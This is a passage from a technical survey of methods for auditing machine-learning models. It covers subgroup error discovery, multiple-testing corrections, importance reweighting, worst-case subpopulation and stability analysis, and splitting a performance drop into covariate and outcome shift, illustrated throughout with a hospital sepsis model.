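E[ℓ | case is in S] > E[ℓ] + ε,

where ε is a margin that the examiner chooses. If the model errs on 15% of all patients and the margin is 10 percentage points, the error rate in S must be above 25%. This condition is too easy to meet on its own. The set of all misclassified patients has an error rate of 100%, but knowing that doesn't help anyone. Yu and colleagues therefore also require the group to be as coherent as possible, so that a person can say what its members have in common.

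A case can belong to a subgroup to varying degrees. For example, a parked car can hide a pedestrian slightly or almost completely. *GH-ESD* (2025) scores how well each case matches a description, and looks for descriptions where the error rises consistently with the score.

### Searching tables

In a table, any combination of attribute values describes a coherent group, but the number of combinations makes the search difficult. Ten attributes with four values each give 40 groups defined by one attribute, 720 defined by two and 7,680 defined by three. Two programs from 2021, SliceLine and DivExplorer, deal with this using frequent itemset mining (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *VISLIX*). Retailers use the same technique to find products that customers often buy together.

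*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes SliceLine, which starts with groups defined by one attribute, discards any below a minimum size, and lists those with the worst scores. It then combines attributes and updates the list until it reaches a set number of attributes. It can skip most combinations because adding an attribute never makes a group larger. If the minimum is ten patients and only eight are on dialysis, no combination that includes dialysis can qualify.

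Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) explain in *HiBug2* that error rates can rise or fall when a condition is added to a subgroup's definition. A model might do about as well as usual on patients over 80 and on patients admitted at weekends, yet fail on patients over 80 who are admitted at weekends. An examiner who checks one attribute at a time would miss this.

SliceLine's score balances a group's error rate against its size:

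score = α (e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α) (n / n_S − 1),

where e_S and e are the average errors in the group and overall, n_S and n are the numbers of cases, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Only groups with a positive score are returned. Suppose the model errs on 15% of 1,000 patients, but on 40% of a group of 100. With α at its default of 0.6, the score is 0.6 × 1.67 − 0.4 × 9 = −2.6, so SliceLine leaves the group out. With α at 0.95 the score is 1.1 and the group appears. A hospital that relied on the default could miss a group of patients with nearly three times the usual error rate.

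DivExplorer uses a simpler central quantity, divergence, which *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) defines as the difference between a statistic in a group and the same statistic in the whole dataset. The examiner can leave out cases that don't bear on the question. For example, to find groups in which the sepsis score misses unusually many cases, the hospital would drop patients without sepsis and count each missed case as 1.

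SliceLine requires categories, so someone has to divide ages into bands, and badly chosen bands can hide a group for which the model fails. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this by adapting a method from research on exam fairness. It sorts the cases by age and keeps a running total of the model's errors, each measured relative to the average error. If the errors have nothing to do with age, the total stays close to zero. If the model underestimates the risk of everyone over 80, the total drifts away from zero and returns only as those patients are added. After scaling, the largest deviation exceeds 1.358 by chance only 5% of the time. If it exceeds that, the algorithm splits the data at the age where the largest deviation occurs and repeats the process in each part. A similar test on the squared errors detects groups whose predictions are erratic rather than consistently too high or too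 low.

### Searching images and text

An X-ray or a doctor's note has no columns to combine into subgroups. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, instead uses an embedding, a list of numbers for each image that places similar images close together. The embedding comes from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, so it can place phrases in the same space. Domino groups images that are similar in content and that the model gets wrong in similar ways, then looks for the phrase closest to each group. It doesn't need access to the internals of the model being diagnosed. Such methods can produce poor phrases, and Chen and colleagues cite "a photo of setup by banana" as an example.

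Yu and colleagues aim for coherence more directly. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding, and define a group's manifold compactness as the average number of these links that each member has to other members. Their algorithm gives every image i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ w_i ℓ_i + λ Σ Σ w_i w_j q_ij, subject to Σ w_i ≤ m,

where q_ij is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise, and m limits the size of the group. The first term favours images with large errors and the second favours images linked to one another, with λ setting the balance. The images with the largest weights form the group. A person still has to look at them and work out what they share.

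HiBug2 instead describes the images before it groups them. A GPT model proposes attributes, such as background clutter or visibility, and tags every image with a value for each. HiBug2 then searches the table of tags for groups of at least ten images on which the classifier does poorly. Chen and colleagues tried this on three classifiers that identify types of bear, including teddy bears. They looked for combinations of three tags on which accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the classifier's average, and found 1,086, 499 and 384 of them for the three classifiers. One such group was white teddy bears that weren't holding anything, which the classifier confused with polar bears.

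*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that works only on a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predicts the class, such as melanoma, from those concepts alone. The method takes the misclassified images, finds the concepts that most influence the predictions, and groups images with similar scores on those concepts. It then describes each group by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it. This explains an error more directly than a caption from a separate model, but it requires access to the network's internals. A hospital with a vendor's ordinary model could train its own concept bottleneck model, but it would then be studying the new model's errors.

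### Testing the search with planted failures

To test a search algorithm, experimenters need to know which subgroup it should find, so they plant a failure or use data where one is already known. Konforti and colleagues built a dataset of pairs of handwritten digits for a model to add. They coloured 90% of the pairs showing two 1s red. A model trained on these images tends to rely on the colour and make mistakes on the pairs of 1s that aren't red. The algorithm succeeds if it returns a group of those pairs.

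The usual measure of success is Precision@10. For each planted group, the experimenters calculate what share of each discovered group's ten most typical members belongs to the planted group, and keep the highest share. Precision@10 is the average of these highest shares over all the planted groups. If there are two planted groups and their highest shares are nine out of ten and five out of ten, Precision@10 is 0.70.

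The table shows Konforti and colleagues' results for concept bottleneck models trained in two stages. GEORGE and Spotlight are earlier methods that search a model's internal embedding.

| Dataset | Known failures | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds over water, water birds over land | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
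| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Digit sums | Pairs of 1s that aren't red, rare pairs of 2s | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE has a clear lead on two of the datasets, a small one on Waterbirds, and none on MetaShift. The results for ordinary networks, which CB-SLICE cannot run on, matter more to a hospital with a vendor's model. On those networks, the best other method scored between 0.53 and 0.75, depending on the dataset. Yu and colleagues tested their own method on dcbench, a public collection of models with known failures, and it scored between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the type of failure. Domino scored between 0.36 and 0.53. So even the better methods often return groups in which about half of the most typical members are unrelated to the known failure.

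Precision@10 can also make a group look purer than it is, because it counts only the first ten members. On Waterbirds, Domino scored 0.72, but on average only 17% of each matching group belonged to the known failure, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE. The metric also leaves out real failures that nobody planted. CB-SLICE found that one model often misread a 3 on the right as a 2, but this useful finding did not count towards its score.

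Chen and colleagues call for a standard benchmark because the methods' workflows are so different that they are hard to compare fairly. Their own evaluation illustrates the difficulty. They judged HiBug2 partly by how much a model improved after retraining on images from the groups it found, and HiBug2 beat its predecessor on this measure. But that improvement is a poor guide to how HiBug2 compares with Domino on planted failures, where it did worse on three of the four datasets in the table. It is also of limited use to someone who can't retrain the model. The dcbench collection is a step towards a standard, but Yu and colleagues point out that such a benchmark requires someone to have labelled the relevant groups.

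### Whether people draw the right conclusions

To act on a group of images, an examiner has to turn it into a true claim about the model, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow". In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often people manage this. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. Some groups came from Domino or a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the detector's errors. The researchers then found more photographs that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

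Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs to test, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The algorithms can therefore help, but more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong even with Domino.

People's descriptions were no more accurate when the groups were coherent. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all the groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms select for errors. Suppose the detector misses giraffes that are lying down no more often than other giraffes. An algorithm could still group together the ones the detector missed, and the user would see a convincing set of failures on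 giraffes lying down. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups.

The remedy is to check the claim on every case that fits it, including those the algorithm did not select. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that makes this easier by using a language model to label a whole dataset by any criterion the user writes. VISLIX similarly lets users define a group in words and see the model's performance on it. In *Divisi* (2025), 13 practitioners thought aloud while they explored subgroups with an interactive tool. The tool helped them notice surprising patterns and explore more thoroughly, but this doesn't show that the patterns would hold up on new cases. Doctors looking at their own patients' records might do better than students looking at photographs, though they may also be quicker to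 accept an explanation that fits what they already believe.

### False alarms from testing many groups

Suppose the hospital tests 200 subgroups, and the model works equally well in all of them. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so the hospital should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 subgroups to look significantly worse or better than average. If the tests were independent, the chance of no false alarms would be 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 28,500. Subgroups usually overlap, which doesn't change the expected number of false alarms but makes them cluster. Several related findings can look like strong evidence even if they all come from chance errors on the same few patients.

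*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced an early search program called Slice Finder, warned that some groups would look problematic by chance. In Debelak's simulations, when there was no real difference between groups, SliceLine with α at 0.9 still reported a failing group in 94% of datasets of 100 cases and 3% of datasets of 1,000. At that setting, a group containing half the cases qualifies with an error only 11% above average, which is very common in small samples. SliceLine's default setting never gave a false alarm, but it also missed every real difference. FairTree's false-alarm rate stayed near or below 5% throughout.

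HiBug2 has a minimum group size but no significance test, so some of its 1,086 groups may be due to chance. One of the bear classifiers was right about 78% of the time on a separate test set. If its true accuracy on some group of ten images is also 78%, it has a 5% chance of getting at least five wrong, which is enough for the group to count as a failure. The risk is lower for larger groups, but the search covers very many combinations.

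The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 subgroups, each would need a p-value below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and aims to limit the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most q × r / 200, where q is the share of false alarms the examiner will accept. It then flags the first r groups. With q at 10%, it would flag at least the first eight groups if the eighth p-value was at most 0.004.

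Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed corrections that account for overlap between groups. To certify that no group does worse than some bound, they repeatedly resample the data with replacement and recompute every group's results. The largest deviation in each sample, adjusted for group size, shows how far the most extreme group can deviate by chance. To flag groups with a problem, they instead limit the expected share of flags that are false, because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one. They used the second method on COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The audit covered 58 combinations of race, sex and age among 6,781 people, and required only the tool's predictions and the outcomes.

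Another remedy is to search for groups in one part of the data and confirm them in another. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example of why this is necessary. The paper examines a language model's answers to 115 questions about documents, using 34 properties of the questions and documents. In the half of the data used for searching, error rates differed by at least 10 percentage points for 20 of the properties. The most convincing difference was for a high density of named entities, at 36 points with a p-value of 0.008. Multiplying that p-value by 34, to account for the 34 properties tested, gives 0.28, which is unremarkable. In the other half of the data, the difference shrank to 5 points.

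Adding confirmation to a correction reduces false alarms further. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors at random, so that any pattern was due to chance, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still flagged at least one pattern in 4.6% of trials on these questions. Requiring confirmation in the other half of the data reduced this to 1.4%. But splitting the data makes real failures harder to detect. In simulations with 115 to 160 cases, their own decoy-based method had less than a 10% chance of confirming a real difference of 15 percentage points. The difference had to be at least 36 points for the method to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

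### Small groups in clinical audits

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* reports a typical clinical audit of a recent model that predicts death within 30 days using data from the first six hours of an intensive care stay. The model's overall AUROC was 0.897 on 9,806 patients held back from training, but 0.853 (95% confidence interval 0.829 to 0.875) for the 1,840 patients aged 80 or over. The audit flagged five subgroups in total, without correcting for the number of tests.

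The lower AUROC for the oldest patients would probably remain significant after correcting for 20 tests. It is almost four standard errors below the overall figure, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.0002, and the corrected threshold would be 0.0025. But as with the sepsis model on the wards, the lower AUROC may only mean that these patients are harder to rank, because the subgroup excludes the easy comparisons with healthier young people. The hospital should also compare calibration and missed cases by age before deciding that the model fails older people.

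The groups that matter most are often too small to show clearly whether the model does worse on them. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports 29 subgroups, 25 of which had fewer than 300 women with cancer. For images from one manufacturer's machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than with human readers, but with only 35 cancers in the group, that is a difference of two women. Similarly, if the model at the hospital with 100 sepsis cases has an 80% chance of catching each case, whatever the ward, there is still a 12% chance that it catches six or fewer of the ten cases on a particular ward. Any minimum group size for comparing missed cases should therefore count only patients with the condition.

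*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* handles both problems carefully, although it measures disagreement between two models rather than the errors of one. It specified 158 subgroups of intensive care patients in advance and used a resampling-based correction that allows for overlap between them. The two models clearly differed in a few subgroups, but only one of these, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for the result to be adequately supported. An audit that ranked subgroups by estimate alone would have put cardiac patients aged 80 or over first, because they had the largest estimate on the study's combined index of disagreement and mortality.

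An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, list three explanations for a clean result: there is no disparity, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small. The printed output looks the same in each case. A hospital can rule out the last explanation by reporting the smallest difference it could have detected in each group.

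Hospitals can also search for subgroups beyond those defined by age, sex and ethnicity. *A deep learning ECG model* describes an audit of a model that detects blocked heart arteries. The researchers took predictions with a probability above 50% and checked whether each recorded diagnosis code was unusually common or rare among the patients the model got wrong. They set the false discovery rate at 1%, which is strict enough for such a broad search.

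### Causes and missing groups

Confirming a subgroup establishes where the errors are in the available data, but not what causes them. Debelak simulated an essay-marking model that gave unfairly low marks for one topic. Boys and girls tended to choose different topics, so sex was associated with the errors although it had no effect of its own. FairTree's running-total test detected a problem in every simulation, but correctly identified the topic as the source in only 66% of them. A hospital could likewise attribute its model's errors on one ward to the patients there, when the cause is a monitor used only on that ward. Investigating causes requires further evidence, which methods such as the SHIFT tests seek by comparing periods or sites.

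A search also can't find failures in patients who are missing from the data, such as pregnant women if the hospital has no records of any. Chen and colleagues tried to predict failures beyond their data by replacing one tag in a known failing group with a similar tag, or by asking a GPT model for likely weaknesses. Performance on the predicted groups was between 8% and 65% lower than average, but checking the predictions still required labelled images of those groups. If a group is in the data but nobody has recorded the attribute that defines it, the hospital can still calculate how badly the model could be doing on any subgroup of a given size by giving more weight to the cases the model gets wrong.

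## Reweighting labelled data to test other populations

A hospital about to open a geriatric ward may want to know how well its sepsis score will perform there before it has any outcomes from the ward. It can estimate this from its existing records by giving the older patients more weight and the younger ones less, so that the records resemble the new ward. It can also search for the mix of existing patients on which the score would perform worst, without having a particular ward in mind. Both analyses need only a log of inputs, predictions and outcomes.

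### Weighting cases to match a known population

Suppose a model errs on 10% of patients under 65 and 30% of older ones. If 80% of one hospital's patients are under 65, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. If only half the patients at another hospital are under 65, the predicted error rate there is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

Importance weighting does this calculation case by case, so it also works when there are too many kinds of patient to list. Each reference case gets a weight equal to the density ratio,

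w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is how common cases with input x are in the reference data and q(x) is how common they are in the target population. The estimated error in the target population is the average of w(x) × loss over the reference cases. In the example, a younger patient has a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and an older one a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Among 1,000 reference patients, the 80 errors on younger patients count as 50 and the 60 errors on older patients count as 150. That makes 200 errors per 1,000, or 20%.

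This calculation is valid under covariate shift, meaning that patients with the same inputs have the same chance of an error in both populations. That is a strong assumption if age is the only input used for weighting. If the older patients are mostly 70 at the first hospital and mostly 85 at the second, the true error could be well above 20%.

With many inputs, it isn't feasible to count how common each combination is. A standard solution is to train a classifier to tell reference cases from deployment cases. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a case an 80% chance of coming from the deployment data, that case's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. This requires inputs from the new population but not outcomes. However, errors in the classifier cause errors in the weights. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), a study of guarantees on error rates under covariate shift, found that estimated weights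 required far more data than known ones.

The weights are easier to work out when researchers choose the sample themselves. In a nested case–control study, they measure an expensive input, such as a new blood marker, for the patients who fell ill and only a selection of those who did not. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* shows that performance estimates from such studies are biased unless they use the sampling weights. Among the hospital's 1,000 patients, for example, the model gave 80 correct alerts and 220 false ones at the 20% threshold. If researchers kept all 100 patients with sepsis but only a random one in nine of the others, about 24 false alerts would remain, and the positive predictive value would appear to be 77%. Counting each sampled patient without sepsis nine times brings it back to 27%.

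### What weights cannot supply

Large weights make an estimate depend on few patients. A common rule of thumb for measuring this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. For the 1,000 patients above, it is 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients are over 90, and the hospital wants to estimate the model's error rate at a nursing home where half the residents are over 90, those 10 patients each get a weight of 50 and the effective sample size falls to about 40. One more error among those 10 would raise the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points.

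If the reference data contain nobody over 90, p(x) is zero for those patients, and the weight is undefined because it divides by p(x). *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) gives the example that data from an emergency department can't reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events happen only in intensive care. The danger is that software will still return a number, based on whichever available patients are closest to the missing ones.

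Weights based on inputs also fail when the outcome changes for patients with the same inputs. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares this with an easier case, using CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of them outside the system's scope. The system answers only when it is confident enough. In the easier case, out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, and the share of the system's answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the inputs stayed the same and the outcomes changed, every density ratio was 1, so reweighting had no effect. Restoring accuracy required new labels, and even with them the share of requests answered roughly halved.

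Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point out that it usually takes an explicit test to verify that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. Such a test needs outcomes from the new population, which the hospital does not yet have. A weighted estimate is therefore a forecast, and the hospital should check it against the first outcomes from the new ward. Data-pipeline faults also break the method because they change what an input value means.

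### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Often the hospital doesn't know which population it will meet next. It can then ask how badly the model does on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of its patients. Consider a second model and four equal groups of patients, with these error rates:

| | No lactate test ordered | Lactate test ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 5% | 10% |
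| 65 or over | 15% | 30% |

The average error is 15%. The worst half of the patients is the two older groups, whose average error is 22.5%. The worst quarter is the group with 30% error. A subpopulation can also include part of a group. The worst third contains all of the worst group and a third of the next, and its average error is 26.25%.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define this quantity in general. The examiner chooses attributes Z, such as age and ward, and a minimum share α. If μ(Z) is the expected loss for cases with attributes Z, then

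W_α = the largest average of μ(Z) over any subpopulation with a share of at least α.

This equals the average of μ(Z) over the fraction α of cases where μ(Z) is highest, apart from splitting ties at the cut-off. Investors call the same formula conditional value-at-risk and use it to measure the average loss on their worst days. It is also a form of importance weighting in which no weight may exceed 1/α. For the worst half (α = 1/2), patients in the two older groups get a weight of 2 and everyone else gets 0.

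The choice of Z determines how pessimistic the estimate is. If Z included the outcome and every input, the worst 15% of patients could just be those the model got wrong. If Z is age alone, the analysis can't reveal that the model does worse on older patients who have had a lactate test. Unlike SliceLine, this method doesn't require dividing continuous attributes into bands.

The log records whether the model erred on each patient but not μ(Z), so the examiner must estimate it. Li and colleagues train a second model on one part of the data to predict the first model's loss from Z. In the rest of the data, they select the cases with the highest predicted losses, average those predictions, and correct for the difference between predicted and actual losses, which gives essentially the average actual loss of the selected cases. They then swap the parts of the data and average the results. Splitting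 the data keeps chance errors from inflating the estimate, as it does when confirming subgroups. But if the second model fails to identify the difficult patients, the estimate will be too low.

The examiner can also set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share of the population for which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. In the example, a limit of 20% error gives a share of 62.5%, because the two older groups plus half of the next-worst group have an average error of 20%. Any subpopulation containing at least 62.5% of the patients is within the limit. A model that stayed within the limit for any 10% of patients would be much more robust.

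Li and colleagues applied the method to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data on 4,788 patients. A simple linear regression did about as well as three other methods, even on the worst 5% of patients. But on those patients, every model's loss was up to six times its average. The loss is the squared error in the square root of the dose, so this doesn't mean that the predicted doses were six times further from the right one.

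They also compared four models that identify land use in satellite images. On images from 2002 to 2013, all four had an accuracy of about 60%. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP did best in the worst-case analysis. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, it was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. So the worst-case analysis of old data identified the model that later did best. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison of four models, and researchers already had reason to expect CLIP to perform well under new conditions.

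### Choosing which variables may shift

The worst half in the example contains only patients aged 65 or over. If the hospital wants to know what would happen if doctors ordered tests differently for the same patients, that answer is of little use. Subbaswamy and colleagues let the examiner sort the variables into those whose distribution must stay fixed, those that may shift given the fixed ones, and the rest, which follow from the first two as before. With fixed variables Z, shifting variables W and remaining variables V, the data factor as

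p(Z) p(W | Z) p(V | W, Z),

and only the middle term changes. The worst subpopulation must then take the same share of patients from every value of Z. With age fixed in the example, the worst half contains half of the younger patients and half of the older ones. It takes those with lactate tests in both cases, and its error is (10% + 30%) / 2 = 20% rather than 22.5%.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on their own sepsis model, using records from an emergency department where doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients. They held demographics and the presence of sepsis fixed and let test orders shift. In the worst 39% of the 10,000 evaluation patients, the ordering rate was 23%. Doctors at a second hospital in the same network, which had a similar patient population, also ordered the test for 23% of patients. The model's accuracy there was close to the worst-case estimate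 and within its 95% confidence interval.

Few studies of worst-case methods include a check like this at a real second site. But the worst case is only meant to be a lower limit on accuracy, so the close match could be partly luck. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis and a model that never predicted it would be right 97.9% of the time. The hospital would do better to use a loss that counts missed cases separately.

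The link between being tested and having sepsis also weakened as the subpopulations got smaller and the model performed worse on them. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would deteriorate at hospitals that test widely rather than selectively, although doubling the ordering rate did little harm. A hospital could warn its staff about this. Li and colleagues argue that the proof behind the confidence intervals is wrong and that the estimator doesn't fully correct for errors in its first stage. They dispute the margin of error, not the idea of holding some variables fixed.

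### The smallest shift that makes a model unacceptable

To calculate a worst case, the hospital must choose a share such as 20% or 5%, which is hard to justify. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, reverse the question. The examiner sets the highest tolerable loss, which people can usually judge from experience, and calculates the smallest shift that would exceed it. They measure the size of a shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q / p), which is zero when the two populations are the same and grows as they move apart. The stability of the model at a limit y is

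I_y = the smallest divergence for which the average loss reaches y.

The solution gives each case a weight proportional to exp(λ × loss), with λ just large enough to reach the limit. In the four-group example, raising the average error from 15% to 20% requires a λ of about 5.2. The groups' shares change from 25% each to 13%, 17%, 22% and 48%, in order of increasing error, and the divergence is 0.13. The shares are easier to interpret than the divergence, because the hospital can ask whether older patients with lactate tests could plausibly grow from a quarter of its patients to nearly half.

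Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put a similar measure on a scale from 0 to 1. Their s-value is exp(−divergence) for the smallest shift that would overturn a finding, so a value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough. In the example, the finding that the model's error is below 20% has an s-value of exp(−0.13), or about 0.88. They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but they base this on their own experience and say the threshold should depend on the shifts one expects.

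The s-value can also be calculated for shifts in only one variable's distribution. This reveals a difference between two datasets in Anscombe's quartet, a set of four small datasets with almost identical regression lines and p-values. In the first, an unrestricted shift could eliminate the slope, with an s-value of 0.465, but changing only the input's distribution could not. In the second, where the points follow a curve, changing only the input's distribution could eliminate the slope, with an s-value of 0.63.

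Stability measures cannot account for groups that are missing from the data. In the four-group example, no reweighting can push the error above 30%. The model would therefore appear perfectly stable at a limit of 35%, but only because the data contain no group with a higher error. Estimates also become less precise when the limit is close to the highest observed losses, because they then depend on a few extreme cases. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimation method can avoid this loss of precision.

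### Moving the data as well as reweighting them

Real shifts can include values that the reference data don't contain, for example because of measurement errors. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches for the smallest combination of reweighting and altered inputs that raises the loss to a set limit. Two settings control the penalty on each kind of change. An infinite penalty on altering inputs leaves only reweighting, as in the earlier stability measures. The method alters inputs without changing outcomes, which suits measurement errors better than real changes in a patient's condition.

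In tests on income, insurance and COVID-19 data, models trained to withstand altered inputs were the most stable when the stability measure penalised alterations only lightly, and models trained to do well on difficult cases were the most stable when it penalised reweighting only lightly. A good result on one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence of stability under the other. Blanchet and colleagues also measured stability when only one input could change. For two models predicting whether Californians earned more than $50,000, the indicator for being American Indian was among the most sensitive inputs. In a follow-up check, one model's accuracy dropped from 82% to 72% for the racial group on which it did worst. For neural networks, the search generally uses gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small input changes. Someone with only outside access would need many queries to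 approximate them.

*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) describes a simpler method that only requires querying the model. The examiner chooses a new average for an input, and the method finds the closest dataset with that average. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, here the smallest total of squared distances needed to move one set of points onto another. To raise average lactate by 0.5, the method adds 0.5 to every patient's value. With two patients, the squared changes total 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, whereas adding 1 to a single patient's value would give a total of 1.

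The method was tested on the Adult Income dataset, which has 48,842 records, by shifting an input's average to values ranging from its 5th percentile to its 95th. Raising or lowering the average age or years of education changed nearly 10% of predictions. Another test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing, and a network with 91% accuracy. Brightening the images changed almost 20% of the network's predictions, while darkening them had little effect. With brighter images, the network predicted fewer sandals and sneakers and more ankle boots.

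These figures are not error rates, because the altered people don't exist and so have no true income. Some changes in prediction may be correct, since an older or better-educated person may well earn more. The brightness result is more worrying, because brightening a photograph of a sandal doesn't change what it shows. Adding ten years to everyone's age while leaving their jobs and marital status alone also produces some implausible people, although Monteiro and Loubes argue that keeping the new dataset close to the original makes it realistic. Reweighting avoids implausible cases because it uses only real ones, but it can't create new ones.

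They also found that raising average capital gains made one model appear fairer to women, by bringing the rates of favourable predictions for women and men closer together. A vendor could exploit this by choosing an audit sample that makes its model look fairer, so the hospital should choose the test population itself.

### Restricting worst cases to plausible shifts

Worst-case results can be too pessimistic to be useful. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors order a laboratory test more often for sick patients. With age and disease held fixed, the worst 20% of patients form a subpopulation in which every healthy patient has had the test and no sick patient has. Such a subpopulation can be found in the data because enough healthy patients were tested and enough sick patients were not, but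 no hospital would order tests that way.

Thams and colleagues instead limit how much a patient's chance of being tested can change. They add an amount δ to the log-odds of a test, log(p / (1 − p)), and search for the worst shift within a limit on δ. A δ of 0.88 raises the chance of a test from 11% to 23%, or from 50% to 71%. The examiner can use one δ for everybody or separate ones for sick and healthy patients. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues approximate the loss with a quadratic formula, which avoids large weights. In an experiment on a model that classifies gender from images, the approximation found more damaging shifts than direct reweighting did, and took much less time.

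This answers the objection if the examiner has chosen the right restriction. The examiner has to know which process will change, how it will change and how large the change could be, and has to assume that everything else stays the same. Suppose the hospital allows for a uniform rise in testing, but a new protocol raises it only for confused elderly patients. The real shift would then be outside the set the hospital examined, and the model could do worse than the worst case it calculated. Differences among existing sites, such as the ordering rates of 11% and 23%, are a reasonable starting point for setting limits.

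A poor worst-case result may also reflect patients whose outcomes are hard to predict rather than a bad model. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the best achievable performance differs among patient groups, which makes it hard to define a worst case fairly. One remedy is to test an alternative on the same patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues did this and found that their model was more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on every worst-case subpopulation they examined. A hospital deciding whether to keep a vendor's score could compare it the same way with whatever its staff would use instead.

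## Explaining why performance dropped

Suppose the second hospital in the age example has now recorded outcomes. The model's measured error rate there is 26%, compared with 14% at the first hospital and the 20% predicted by reweighting. The staff want to know where the extra 12 percentage points come from. Methods for dividing up such a drop compare two datasets with recorded outcomes, one from where the model did well and one from where it does worse. Most of these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs.

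### Splitting the drop in two

Suppose the two hospitals' records look like this:

| | Share of patients, first hospital | Share of patients, second hospital | Error rate, first hospital | Error rate, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| 65 or over | 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 14% | 26% |

Applying the first hospital's error rates to the second hospital's mix of patients gives the 20% from reweighting, so the changed mix accounts for 6 points. Switching to the second hospital's error rates while keeping its mix of patients adds the other 6 points, which come from outcome shift. A frozen model gives the same prediction for the same input, so its error rate for that input can change only if the outcomes change.

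In general, let R_old(x) and R_new(x) be the model's average loss on cases with input x in the old and new data, and let E_old and E_new be averages over the inputs in each. Adding and subtracting E_new[R_old] gives

E_new[R_new] − E_old[R_old] = (E_new[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + (E_new[R_new] − E_new[R_old]).

The first bracket is the effect of covariate shift and the second is the effect of outcome shift.

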